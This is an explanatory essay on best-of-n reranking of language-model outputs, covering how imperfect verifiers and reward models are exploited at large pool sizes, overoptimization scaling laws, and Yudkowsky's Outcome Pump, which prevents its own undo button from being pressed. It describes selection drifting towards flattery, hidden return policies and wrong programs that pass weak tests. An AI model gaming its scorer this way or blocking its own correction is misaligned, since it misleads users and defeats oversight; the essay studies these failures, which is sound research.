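|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 7% | 66% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 64.3% | 16.7% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 79.3% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 79.4% | 20.6% | under 0.1% |

After 16 drafts the pool almost always contains a correct answer, but the system still submits a wrong one a fifth of the time, and more drafts won't help. The odds that a generated draft is correct are 3 to 7. The tests pass 90% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones, which multiplies those odds by 9, making them 27 to 7. Tests that passed only 1% of wrong drafts would raise the limit on accuracy to 97%, and a generator that is right 60% of the time would raise it to 93% with the existing tests.

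The harm from passing wrong drafts is hard to see when the pool of drafts is small. Iyengar proves that, with n drafts, such a test falls short of one that never passes a wrong draft by at most n times the rate at which wrong drafts pass. If that rate is one in 1,000, ten drafts lose at most one percentage point. With a single draft, a test can even do harm by rejecting correct work when there is nothing to replace it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, using a model to filter one proposed fix per issue lowered the share resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

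The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that Brown and colleagues tested generated at least one correct answer for 98% of MATH problems, but Iyengar finds that majority voting on the same samples stays near 43% accuracy. For more than half of the problems, then, the system generates a correct answer but returns a wrong one. A majority vote uses no information from outside the generator, and it can't correct a mistake that the generator makes more often than it gets the answer right.

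Getting more opinions on each candidate may not raise the ceiling either. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language models acting as judges, and compared one call to a random judge with the majority verdict from nine such calls. On MATH-500, another set of maths problems, nine calls raised the pass rate for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised it for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio that multiplies the generator's odds fell from 1.84 to 1.79, and success hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so asking again mostly repeated the error. On GPQA's science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. Nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 candidates, raised success by 4.8 percentage points.

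### When the tests have gaps

If a test sometimes passes wrong answers, a weak generator may never catch up with a strong one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this with two sets of simple programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each benchmark's standard tests as the scorer and a much larger set of tests to determine whether a program worked. Among programs that passed the standard tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For several models, the share of passing programs that worked was below GPT-4o's first-attempt success rate, so these models couldn't match a single GPT-4o sample with any number of drafts.

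Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval shows how this happens. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and the generator gets them right 87% of the time. It gets the remaining hard tasks right 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A single draft is right 56% of the time. With unlimited drafts, Iyengar's formula gives 96% on the easy tasks and 37% on the hard ones, for an average of 72%, which is still below a rival that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt.

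Stopping early can also be better, even when generating more drafts takes no resources. Suppose that submitting a wrong program does as much harm as submitting a right one does good. After two failed attempts in this model, the task is almost certainly hard, and on hard tasks the next draft that passes is more likely to be wrong than right, so the best policy is to give up then. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm at four times the benefit in their experiments, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared. For some models the risk grew slowly with more attempts, so larger pools were worthwhile when mistakes did little harm.

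One wrong program that passed the standard tests was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted every number to an integer. The tests contained only integers, so they couldn't detect the error. In that task, any behavior the tests didn't check depended on how the generator happened to write the function.

The score also left code style undecided. Stroebl and colleagues asked the models to follow naming conventions, keep lines short or comment every line, then compared programs that passed only the standard tests with programs that also passed the larger test set. For every model and every instruction, the programs that failed the larger set followed the style instructions less well. The standard tests had scored both groups equally, so drawing more samples would not have favoured the tidier group, and the link between untidy code and errors the standard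 tests missed came from the generators.

These results come from short Python tasks with human-written tests, and the models are now old. Iyengar confirmed that a fixed test suite's errors depend on the generator's ability, using the same samples and also competitive programming problems. This confirmation is easy to misread because Iyengar measured how often wrong programs pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured how often passing programs are wrong. As ability increases, the first rate rises, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval, and the second falls.

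A strong model's wrong programs pass the tests far more often than a weak model's, but a smaller share of the passing programs users see are wrong, because the strong model writes fewer wrong programs to begin with. Suppose that every correct program passes. If a strong model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, then 5% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, then 12% of its passing programs are wrong.

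Iyengar also found that scorers with graded scores can avoid part of this problem. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong maths answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. The stronger model's answers generally scored higher, whether right or wrong. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. This adjustment isn't possible with a program that reports only pass or fail.

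### The generator under a condition

Writers on AI safety have also described prompts as conditions, and their account suggests where a reranked system's remaining aims might come from. In *Janus' Simulators*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes an early GPT model that gave a stupid answer to a question, then a smart one when asked how a super-smart AI would answer it. The pseudonymous writer Janus concludes that such a model is a simulator, which works out how a text would continue. On this view, any honesty or ambition in the output belongs to the character in the text.

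*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) argues that a condition sorts outcomes by how likely they are, not by how well they meet some goal. If someone asks for a lot of paperclips, the likely continuation is a person going to a shop and buying them, not a machine that turns the world into paperclips.

A pass-or-fail scorer applies a condition more exactly than a prompt does. A generator may follow a prompt incorrectly or not at all, but discarding the drafts that fail leaves exactly those of the generator's drafts that meet the condition. If a fraction s of drafts pass, each reply takes about 1/s drafts on average.

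Suppose the shop's generator writes in the style of three characters, and the owner sends only replies whose predicted chance of a sale is above a threshold.

| Character | Share of drafts | Pass rate, low mark | Share of replies, low mark | Pass rate, high mark | Share of replies, high mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest clerk | 90% | 10% | 66.7% | 0.01% | 2.3% |
| Pushy seller | 9% | 40% | 26.7% | 1% | 22.6% |
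| Swindler | 1% | 90% | 6.7% | 30% | 75.2% |

With the low pass mark, the honest clerk still writes two-thirds of the replies, no matter how many drafts the system makes. The clerk has aims that the scorer doesn't measure, such as telling the customer the truth. With the high mark, the swindler writes most of the replies. If swindlers tend to hide the returns policy, the assistant will now hide it often, although the sales forecast doesn't cover returns. The characters supply the aims that the scorer doesn't measure, as the simulator view holds, but the pass mark strongly affects which character writes the reply.

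The arithmetic of reranking is the same for any generator, but the idea that its drafts come from characters is a hypothesis about why certain traits occur together in them. The hypothesis fits best when the generator has learned only to predict varied text. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* says training might instead produce a model that has its own goal and predicts well only because doing so serves that goal. Further training also changes the characters. According to *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* (2023), training a model to be a helpful assistant may build in one character's values so that they no longer depend on the prompt. It also warns that heavy reinforcement learning with a rare, distant reward could teach a model unpredictable ways of reaching that reward. Reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer is closer to this kind of training than ordinary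 text prediction is.

The essay calls a system "goal agnostic" if it has no preferences about the outside world until someone supplies a condition. A pure predictor told to play chess well will try to win the way a strong player in a recorded game would. It won't seize computers to improve its odds, because the condition leaves the rest of its training in place. This is the strongest argument that the system's character comes from its generator.

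The finished system can still have a goal of its own. In the discussion below the essay, its author says that a thermostat may be goal agnostic but one set to 72 degrees is not. Similarly, a shop that permanently attaches a sales scorer to a generator has given the combined system a goal. The author also does not recommend even a quantilizer over humanlike actions if its target is badly specified, since some humans are dangerous and the wrong target could select for them.

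### The outcome pump

A thought experiment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky seems to show that conditioning is not safe. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you own an Outcome Pump. The pump is a mindless device containing a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, so if you choose heads and flip a coin, you see heads. It can also make a reset less likely for better outcomes.

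In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, you set the pump so that a reset becomes less likely as your mother gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump has a button for users who regret their wish, but it also makes any future in which someone presses the button extremely unlikely, so a burning beam falls on you before you can reach it. If you rule out explosions, your mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality.

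The pump is a reranked system. Physics generates the futures, your setting scores them, and each reset discards a future. The result on ties therefore applies, so the pump does not change the natural proportions among futures with the same score. The table uses invented figures for three ways she might leave the building and shows how often each occurs among the futures in which she leaves.

| How she leaves | Distance | Natural chance | Pump requires only that she leaves | Chance of keeping a future is proportional to distance | That chance rises tenfold every 10 metres |
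|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters carry her out | 20 m | 5% | 83.2% | 90.4% | 4.8% |
| She jumps from a window | 10 m | 1% | 16.6% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| An explosion throws her out | 60 m | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 95.1% |

If the pump requires only that she leaves, firefighters are the usual answer, because they are the usual way out. Favouring distance mildly makes little difference. The explosion wins only when the setting favours distance so steeply that it outweighs how rare explosions are. Yudkowsky doesn't say how steep the setting is. (A best-of-n pump that scored futures by distance would need about 7,000 of them before an explosion became as likely as not.)

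The story shows that a bare condition leaves a great deal to luck, though not that every bare condition leads to disaster. Even with the mildest setting, one departure in six is through the window, and the wish doesn't include her survival.

The pump is also no safer than the ordinary ways of satisfying the wish. If firefighters had one chance in ten million of reaching her and an explosion had one in a million, granting even the plain wish would usually mean blowing up the building. Yudkowsky adds that the pump breaks down if the wish is too improbable, and the formula for passing drafts implies something similar. When the condition is very demanding, most drafts that pass do so because of faults in the test. If one draft in a million does what the owner wants, and one in 1,000 fools the test, only 0.1% of passing drafts are what the owner wanted.

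Unlike physics, a generator that models human writing is biased towards what people would find acceptable. Yudkowsky observes that a person asked to save your mother wouldn't consider blowing up the building. A generator that imitates such people will seldom propose it, so its drafts will already meet many of the requirements the wish leaves unstated. In a note from 2024, Yudkowsky says that the story was always about how complicated a thing one must get an AI to want, not whether it could understand human values. In a reranked system, the generator can supply some of that complexity while the scorer stays simple. This works only as long as the scorer doesn't select strongly for the rare drafts that violate those requirements.

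### What a finer scorer would settle

One could object that ties come from crude scorers. A reward model scores each reply to many decimal places, so two different replies almost never tie, and nothing is left for the generator to determine.

The objection is right that tiny preferences can matter. Only the order of the scores counts, so a bonus of a millionth of a point for the shop's casual replies would have the same effect as breaking ties in their favour. Real reward models have stray preferences, such as the one for wordy replies that the *BiasReducer* edit reduced.

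But a trait shifts only if the score carries some information about it, however finely the scorer divides its scale. If the shop added a small random number to every score, no two drafts would tie, but 80% of replies would still be formal.

Selecting for many traits at once also takes many drafts. If the owner wants a reply to have ten independent traits, each present in half of the drafts, only one draft in 1,024 will have all ten. With 30 such traits, about one in a billion will. Yudkowsky's example of a carefully worded wish, which grows by a clause for every disaster someone thinks of, runs into the same difficulty. In practice, a scorer can settle a few traits firmly or many slightly, and the generator's habits settle the rest.

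A finer score can also select worse answers than a coarse one. Iyengar compared the judges' yes-or-no verdicts with a graded score that combines many weak scorers. On MATH-500, submitting the candidate with the highest combined score gave 86% to 93% correct answers, compared with about 81% with the judges. On GPQA, the same method got about 43% right, while a random pick among the candidates that a single judge call accepted got 46% to 49%. The accuracy of a system that always submits the top-scoring candidate depends on the few candidates that score highest, and on GPQA the combined score was often wrong about those.

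## How the scorer's quality shifts the balance

A scorer can be right about most drafts and wrong about the few it rates highest, as the combined score was on GPQA. There are then three possible answers to what the system pursues. It may pursue the intended criterion, which in the shop is sales that follow from honest advice. It may pursue the function the scorer computes, including its mistakes. Or its replies may mainly reflect the generator's dispositions, meaning what it tends to write when nobody selects among its drafts.

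A perfect scorer ranks all drafts in the same order as the intended criterion, so there is no need to distinguish the scorer's function from that criterion. The effect of an imperfect scorer on the system depends on both the kind and the size of its errors.

### Random errors and consistent errors

Suppose the shop's scorer breaks and gives every draft a new random number. The system still picks the draft with the highest score, but every draft is equally likely to be picked, whatever it contains. The assistant's replies therefore follow the generator's distribution exactly, whether there are four drafts or 4,000.

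A real reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors aren't random in this sense, but they can be arbitrary. For example, a scorer could compute a number from a reply's letters using a scrambling rule unrelated to meaning. Picking the best of 100 drafts with this scorer moves the output by about 3.62 nats, as with any scorer that produces no ties, because some wordings become up to 100 times as likely. Yet about 1% of replies still invent a feature and about 20% are still casual, because those replies are no more likely than others to score high. We would need the scorer's function to predict exactly which draft will win, but we could predict everything a customer would notice from the generator's habits.

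Consistent errors have a different effect from random ones. Suppose two shops have scorers whose scores each have a correlation of 0.3 with a reply's true worth to the owner. The rest of the score is random in the first shop, while in the second it rises with the reply's length, which we assume is unrelated to worth. By the earlier formula for how far a trait shifts, picking the best of 100 drafts raises the average worth by 0.75 standard deviations in both shops. But the average reply stays at 120 words in the first shop and grows to 216 in the second, so the second shop's assistant has a strong habit that came from neither the owner nor the generator. The owner can't detect this habit from the correlation between score and worth, because it is the same in both shops.

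A better scorer can achieve more with far fewer drafts:

| Correlation of score with true worth | Drafts | Rise in score (standard deviations) | Rise in true worth (standard deviations) | KL divergence from generator (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 3.62 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The weak scorer would need about 600 drafts to match what the good one achieves with four. With 100 drafts, the weak scorer moves the output much further from the generator than the good one does with four, and still serves the owner less well. Drawing more drafts increases the scorer's influence, but how much the output improves on the intended criterion depends on how closely the scorer follows that criterion.

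### Why more drafts can lower quality

In this simple model, true worth never falls as n grows, so a poor scorer only wastes drafts. Real systems sometimes do get worse, and *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out when this can happen. The paper calculates the average worth of the selected output by taking the average true worth of the drafts at each score quantile Q, weighting it by the multiplier n × Q^(n−1), and averaging over all quantiles. It proves that this average can fall as n grows only if true worth falls somewhere as the score quantile rises. Quality declines when the drafts with the very highest scores are worse than those a little below them.

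Whether they are worse depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose half of a generator's drafts are good (worth 1) and half are bad (worth 0), and each draft's score is its worth plus a random error. The table shows the chance that a draft with a given high score is good, for three error distributions. In a Laplace distribution, the likelihood of an error falls by the same factor with each extra unit of size. In a heavy-tailed distribution (here Student's t with three degrees of freedom), very large errors are uncommon but never become negligible.

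| Score | Bell-curve errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

A good draft scores 10 if the scorer's error is 9, and a bad draft scores 10 if the error is 10. If the errors follow a bell curve, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so a draft that scores 10 is almost certainly good. With Laplace errors it is 2.7 times as likely, and with heavy-tailed errors only 1.5 times. At a score of 100, the two possible heavy-tailed errors are almost equally likely, so the score barely helps distinguish a good draft from a bad one.

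As the number of drafts n grows, the average quality of the selected draft approaches the best possible if the scorer's errors follow a bell curve and levels off if they follow a Laplace distribution. If the errors are heavy-tailed, quality eventually falls back to the generator's own average, even though the winning score keeps rising. This contradicts the usual assumption that a larger pool always favours the scorer over the generator.

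Quality can even fall below the generator's average if the scorer is more erratic about bad drafts than good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies right and wrong answers whose scores follow two bell curves. Right answers score higher on average, by a gap of g, but the scores of wrong answers spread more widely, by an extra standard deviation of s. The highest of n scores from a bell curve is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations, so the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at around

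n = exp(g² / 2s²)

If g is 1, the turning point comes at about 260 drafts when s is 0.3 and at about 270,000 when s is 0.2. The formula gives only the rough scale, but it shows that a small difference in the scorer's reliability can determine whether anyone sees the decline. An ordinary accuracy test may not predict the decline. In simulations for *Whether or Where?*, a system whose scorer had a rank accuracy of 83% still got worse with more drafts.

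It is less clear how often this happens with real reward models. *Whether or Where?* examined 65 combinations of tasks and reward models, with 32 answers per prompt, and found few failures, all in code generation. In a separate experiment with 256 answers per problem, none of four reward models showed a statistically supported decline on two sets of maths problems, as long as they were given both the question and the answer. When a reward model called Tulu was given only the answers to MATH-500 problems, accuracy peaked at four answers per problem and had fallen by six percentage points at 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder, which kept the input in its usual form, removed the failure, so the cause was largely the unfamiliar format rather than the missing question.

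These results are reassuring only for the pool sizes tested, because a scorer's mistakes about very rare drafts may not show up until pools are much larger.

### Measuring overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then picked the answer with the highest proxy score out of n and checked how the gold model rated it.

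The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the generator, the gain in gold score followed the curve

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, then tested it with up to 60,000.

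Past the peak, the gain falls slowly as drafts are added. If the peak came at 147 drafts, about two-thirds of the maximum gain would remain at 60,000 drafts, and the gain would not reach zero until about 24 million. An engineer could therefore go well past the best pool size and still see an improvement over single drafts.

Larger proxies and more training data made the system better and more robust, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Gao and colleagues connect α and β with different kinds of error. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent bell-curve noise, the real gain is a fixed fraction of the apparent gain, equal to the square of their correlation. With 100 drafts, a scorer with a correlation of 0.3 would seem to improve replies by 8.4 standard deviations but would really improve them by 0.75. Such noise reduces the real gain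 but never makes it fall as the number of drafts grows, so they attribute most of the fall, and most of β, to systematic failures on answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They acknowledge that noise of another shape could cause a fall, which the later work on heavy tails confirms.

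They also varied the generator's size. A generator with 6 billion parameters started with better answers and gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but it didn't overoptimize more. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. This is some evidence that the harmful errors came from the scorer, whichever generator wrote the answers. But they tested only two generator sizes, and the larger study by Zhou and colleagues found that the same scorer misses far more of a strong generator's mistakes than of a weak one's.

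The gold model is itself a scorer trained on human comparisons, so the experiment measures how far a small scorer departs from a larger one rather than from the intended criterion. As Gao and colleagues note, human labels can differ from what people really want, and the setup doesn't capture that difference.

### How much the training data allow

A newer law relates the gain to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that it grows roughly as

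√(smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the KL divergence allowed from the generator. Whichever quantity is smaller holds the system back. With few drafts, the system stays too close to its generator to benefit from a better scorer. With many, it runs out of reliable information about which drafts are good.

Their proof treats the worth of each possible reply as an independent draw from a bell curve, so the scorer's data provide no information about replies that don't appear in them. If those data consist of M comparisons, they cover at most 2M replies. If a share p of all replies is relevant to a given message, the gain is at most √(2 × log(1 + 2pM)) standard deviations, however many drafts the system draws. When p is 1%, the limit is 3.3 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons and 4.5 with a million, so a hundred times as much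 data raises it by little more than a third.

For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so matching K to the data means increasing the number of drafts, n, roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. With more drafts than that, the scorer continues to shape the output, but the extra selection is not based on any further information about the intended criterion.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then drew up to 8,192 drafts for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy size, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

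A curve based on plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square root has a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies, at least with noise-free labels. The evidence for sharply diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Treating replies as independent is also a severe simplification, since a useful reward model learns from one apology how to rate another.

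### The dispute over large pools

If too many drafts can do harm, one might blame best-of-n itself and look for a better selection rule. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, make this case. They measure a scorer's quality by ε², its average squared error over the generator's ordinary drafts. Selection makes any draft at most n times as likely, so the average squared error among the selected outputs can be up to n × ε². The resulting loss in true worth is at most on the order of

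√(n × ε²)

Suppose ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula then allows a loss of about 0.1 with 100 drafts and about 0.5 with 2,500. The dangerous scorer at 100 drafts overrates 1% of drafts by 0.1, while the dangerous one at 2,500 overrates 0.04% of drafts by 0.5. Both scorers have the same average squared error, but the second makes a larger mistake on rarer drafts, and a pool of 2,500 is likely to contain at least one of those drafts.

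A small pool has the opposite drawback, since it may contain no good draft. Huang and colleagues prove that even with the best pool size, best-of-n has a worst-case loss proportional to ε^(2/3), where ε is the scorer's error. When the generator covers good answers well on average, the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε, which is smaller than ε^(2/3) when the scorer is accurate.

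Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, changes the generator's probabilities more gently:

new probability = old probability × (score − λ) / β

Drafts that score below λ get a probability of zero. The designer chooses β, which limits how far the output may move from the generator, and the system computes the λ that makes the probabilities sum to one. Drawing more drafts brings the output closer to this distribution but doesn't make the selection stricter. If the shop used the ranks 1 to 4 as scores and set β to 0.51, λ would be 1. The assistant would then flatter in 59% of replies, recommend a more expensive model in 35% and invent a feature in 6%. Drawing a million drafts would not change these figures, whereas best-of-n would invent a feature every time.

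The table shows how much each method changed accuracy, in percent, compared with single drafts. Phi-3-Mini generated all the answers, and best-of-n used 8,192 drafts.

| Scorer | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (1.4B) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
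| Armo-RM (7B) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The choice of scorer mattered much more than the choice of method. On GSM8K, pessimism prevented the harm done by the OpenAssistant scorer but did not help with the two best scorers. The comparison also gave pessimism an advantage, because the researchers picked the best β for it but kept best-of-n at 8,192 drafts. The scorers' ranking also changed with the task. Armo-RM was slightly ahead on the school-level problems of GSM8K, but on the harder problems of MATH, Llama-RM gained nearly twice as much.

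Sriraman and Block judge best-of-n more favourably because they use different measures. They use the win rate, judged by true quality, instead of average true worth, and the order-based measure described earlier instead of squared error. By these standards, tuned best-of-n is optimal apart from a logarithmic factor, and the pessimistic method can do much worse.

Average worth and win rate differ most when a few drafts are extremely valuable. Suppose one draft in 1,000 would bring the shop an order worth 1,000 ordinary sales. A scorer that overlooks such drafts loses much of the average worth but hardly any win rate, because an enormous order counts as only one win. For answers that are either right or wrong, the two measures agree, and both papers find that tuned best-of-n is close to optimal. This probably explains why pessimism helped so little in the table. Sriraman and Block argue that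 win rate suits open-ended tasks better because people usually judge those answers by comparing them. That seems right for a chatbot's tone, but less so for a shop that earns most of its money from a few large orders.

According to both papers, best-of-n can exploit the scorer's errors if the pool is large enough. Sriraman and Block prove a bound on the loss that includes a term that grows with n times the rate of wrongly ordered pairs. As a remedy, they propose drawing n drafts, ranking them, and returning a random one from the top 1/M, where M stays fixed as n grows. This is in effect Taylor's quantilizer with the generator's drafts as its base distribution. With M = 16, the shop's assistant would invent a feature in 16% of replies and recommend a more expensive model in 84%, however large the pool. Someone still has to choose M, just as they would have to choose n for best-of-n, so the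 remedy mainly protects against a later decision to draw more drafts.

Both remedies are designed to preserve some of the generator's influence by limiting how much selection can amplify any output. This is a sensible precaution when the scorer's rare errors are unknown, but it loses some quality if the scorer is accurate. Yu and colleagues, who propose another pessimistic version of best-of-n, point out that real reward models may not make the worst possible errors, so a method that adapts to their actual weaknesses could be less cautious.

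### From no test to a complete one

Reward models differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to vary only their quality. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) controlled quality more precisely by using sets of program tests as scorers. It used 28 competitive programming problems, each of which the model Qwen3-8B solved in between 0.2% and 69% of attempts. The weakest of the seven scorers accepted every program. Three others rejected about 25%, 50% and 75% of a sample of wrong programs. The last three used each problem's public tests, its private tests, or both, and the combined tests also determined which programs counted as correct.

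Drawing more programs helped mainly when the tests were strong enough to reject wrong ones. A scorer that accepts everything, like one that assigns random scores, leaves the generator's distribution unchanged at any n. Intermediate scorers run into the ceilings described earlier for pass-or-fail tests. If the tests accept every correct program and reject 75% of wrong ones, the selected program is right at most 50% of the time when the generator is right 20% of the time, and at most 4% when the generator is right 1% of the time.

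Yoshiyama and colleagues also tried changing the generator. They had the model invent practice problems related to the target, with tests, and trained it on these without using any tests for the target. With the scorer that accepted everything, this training raised the share of correct programs by 35 percentage points. The results varied little with the strength of the tests used to filter the final programs. But the training barely helped on the nine problems that the original model solved in 10% of attempts or fewer. On those problems, using strong tests to select from the original model's programs worked slightly better than the training, because the tests could identify a rare correct program.

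A developer with a weak scorer may therefore gain more by improving the generator than by drawing more drafts, if the generator already succeeds fairly often. With a strong scorer and a generator that rarely succeeds, drawing more drafts is the better choice. These conclusions come from one small model and 28 problems, but they agree with the formula for pass-or-fail tests.

### What a rising score and falling quality prove

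Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score rose while true quality fell. This looks like strong evidence that a reranked system pursues its scorer's criterion, and it does count against the criterion the designers intended. If more selection makes replies worse by the designers' standard, that standard can't be what best predicts how the replies change.

The rising score is weak evidence that the system's goals come from its scorer, because the average of the highest of n scores can't fall as n grows, whatever the scorer measures. The scorer that scrambles letters would also produce a rising curve, even though customers couldn't tell its assistant from the generator. A rising score shows only that the system selects by score, which its design already guarantees.

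The fall in quality is more informative, but it has at least two possible explanations. If the scorer consistently overrates some trait, such as length or flattery, the winners will increasingly share it. Describing the system as pursuing that trait then helps predict new replies, including those from another generator whose drafts vary in the same trait. If the scorer instead makes occasional huge errors at random, quality rises and then sinks back to the generator's average, and the winners have nothing in common except their scores. In that case, no description shorter than the scorer itself predicts which drafts win, and the generator's dispositions again predict what the replies are like.

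A graph of proxy score and true quality can look the same whether the scorer's errors are random or systematic, at least until quality falls below the generator's average. To tell the two apart, one could check whether the winning replies share a trait that ordinary drafts lack, or have a second scorer, trained on different comparisons, rate the winners. If the first scorer's errors were random, the second should rate most of the overrated winners as ordinary. If both scorers learned the same mistake from similar data, the second will overrate them too, so agreement doesn't prove that the winners are good.

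The fall also depends on what the generator writes. When Schweisthal and colleagues used the OpenAssistant scorer to pick the best of 256 answers, accuracy rose for Gemma and fell slightly for Llama and Qwen. Similarly, suppose the shop's owner is happy with honest recommendations of a more expensive model and objects only to invented features. If the generator never invents features, the same scorer, choosing from 100 drafts, almost always selects a recommendation the owner wants. The scorer still differs from the intended criterion, but the difference no longer affects any reply.

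## When the generator and the scorer are not independent

The shop bought its generator from an outside company and fitted its scorer to its own sales records, so each part could have aims that the other lacked. In many reranked systems, the two parts are more closely related. They may derive from one language model, or even be the same model, and the developer may have used the scorer to train the generator before combining them. Replacing one part is then a poor way to find out what it contributed, because the other part may have many of the same aims.

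### What a scorer keeps from its base model

Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model on people's comparisons of answers. The resulting scorer ranks answers partly as those people would and partly as the original model would.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* showed this by having reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This needs no generator, so it reveals the top and bottom of a scorer's ranking regardless of which answers would be sampled. Two of the scorers had been trained by the same developer on the same comparisons, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

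The team then tested ten leading reward models with 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as success and skill) or communion (such as love and friends). For the positive questions, Llama-based scorers ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based scorers did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based scorers, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based scorers.

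Gemma and Llama show the same difference before anyone turns them into scorers, in the probabilities they give to these words. The team also ran the formula for reward training backwards. If training multiplies each output's probability by exp(reward/β), then any two language models imply a reward that would turn one into the other:

implied reward = β × log(probability under the second model ÷ probability under the first)

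The team weighted this by each token's probability under the two models, so that junk tokens wouldn't dominate. Under the reward that would turn a small Gemma into a small Llama, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

More human data can narrow the gap. The team trained its own scorers from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With another dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. But scorers built on a third model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Two scorers from another group showed a large gap after more than 630,000, perhaps because their training deliberately preserved the base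 model's ability to write.

Ranking single words is very different from ranking replies to customers, and these experiments don't show how often an inherited preference changes which draft wins. They do show that the preference comes from the base model, because the paired scorers differed in nothing else. If the shop's sales records contain no evidence about whether to appeal to a customer's independence or to their family, even a small inherited preference may decide which draft wins. If the generator has the same base model, that preference will probably match what the generator already tends to write, and neither the shop nor the people who made the comparisons will have chosen it.

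### One model in both roles

A language model can also score its own drafts, either by judging them when prompted or simply by how probable it finds them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call the result *sharpening*: the output concentrates on answers that the model already favours. If the reward is the model's own log probability, training with the usual KL penalty leads to

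new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, this squares each probability and rescales the results. For the shop's four kinds of reply, it would raise plain answers from 60% to 79% and cut invented features from 1% to 0.02%. Best-of-n with the same score raises plain answers even more. If the generator drafts four replies and the system returns the one whose kind is most probable under the generator, 97% of replies will be plain, compared with 13% when the system uses the sales scorer.

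Drawing more drafts therefore makes the system follow its generator's preferences more strictly instead of moving it away from them. The KL divergence doesn't show this difference. With four drafts, it is 0.41 nats for self-scoring and 0.52 for the sales scorer, although self-scoring has exaggerated the generator's main habit and the sales scorer has nearly removed it.

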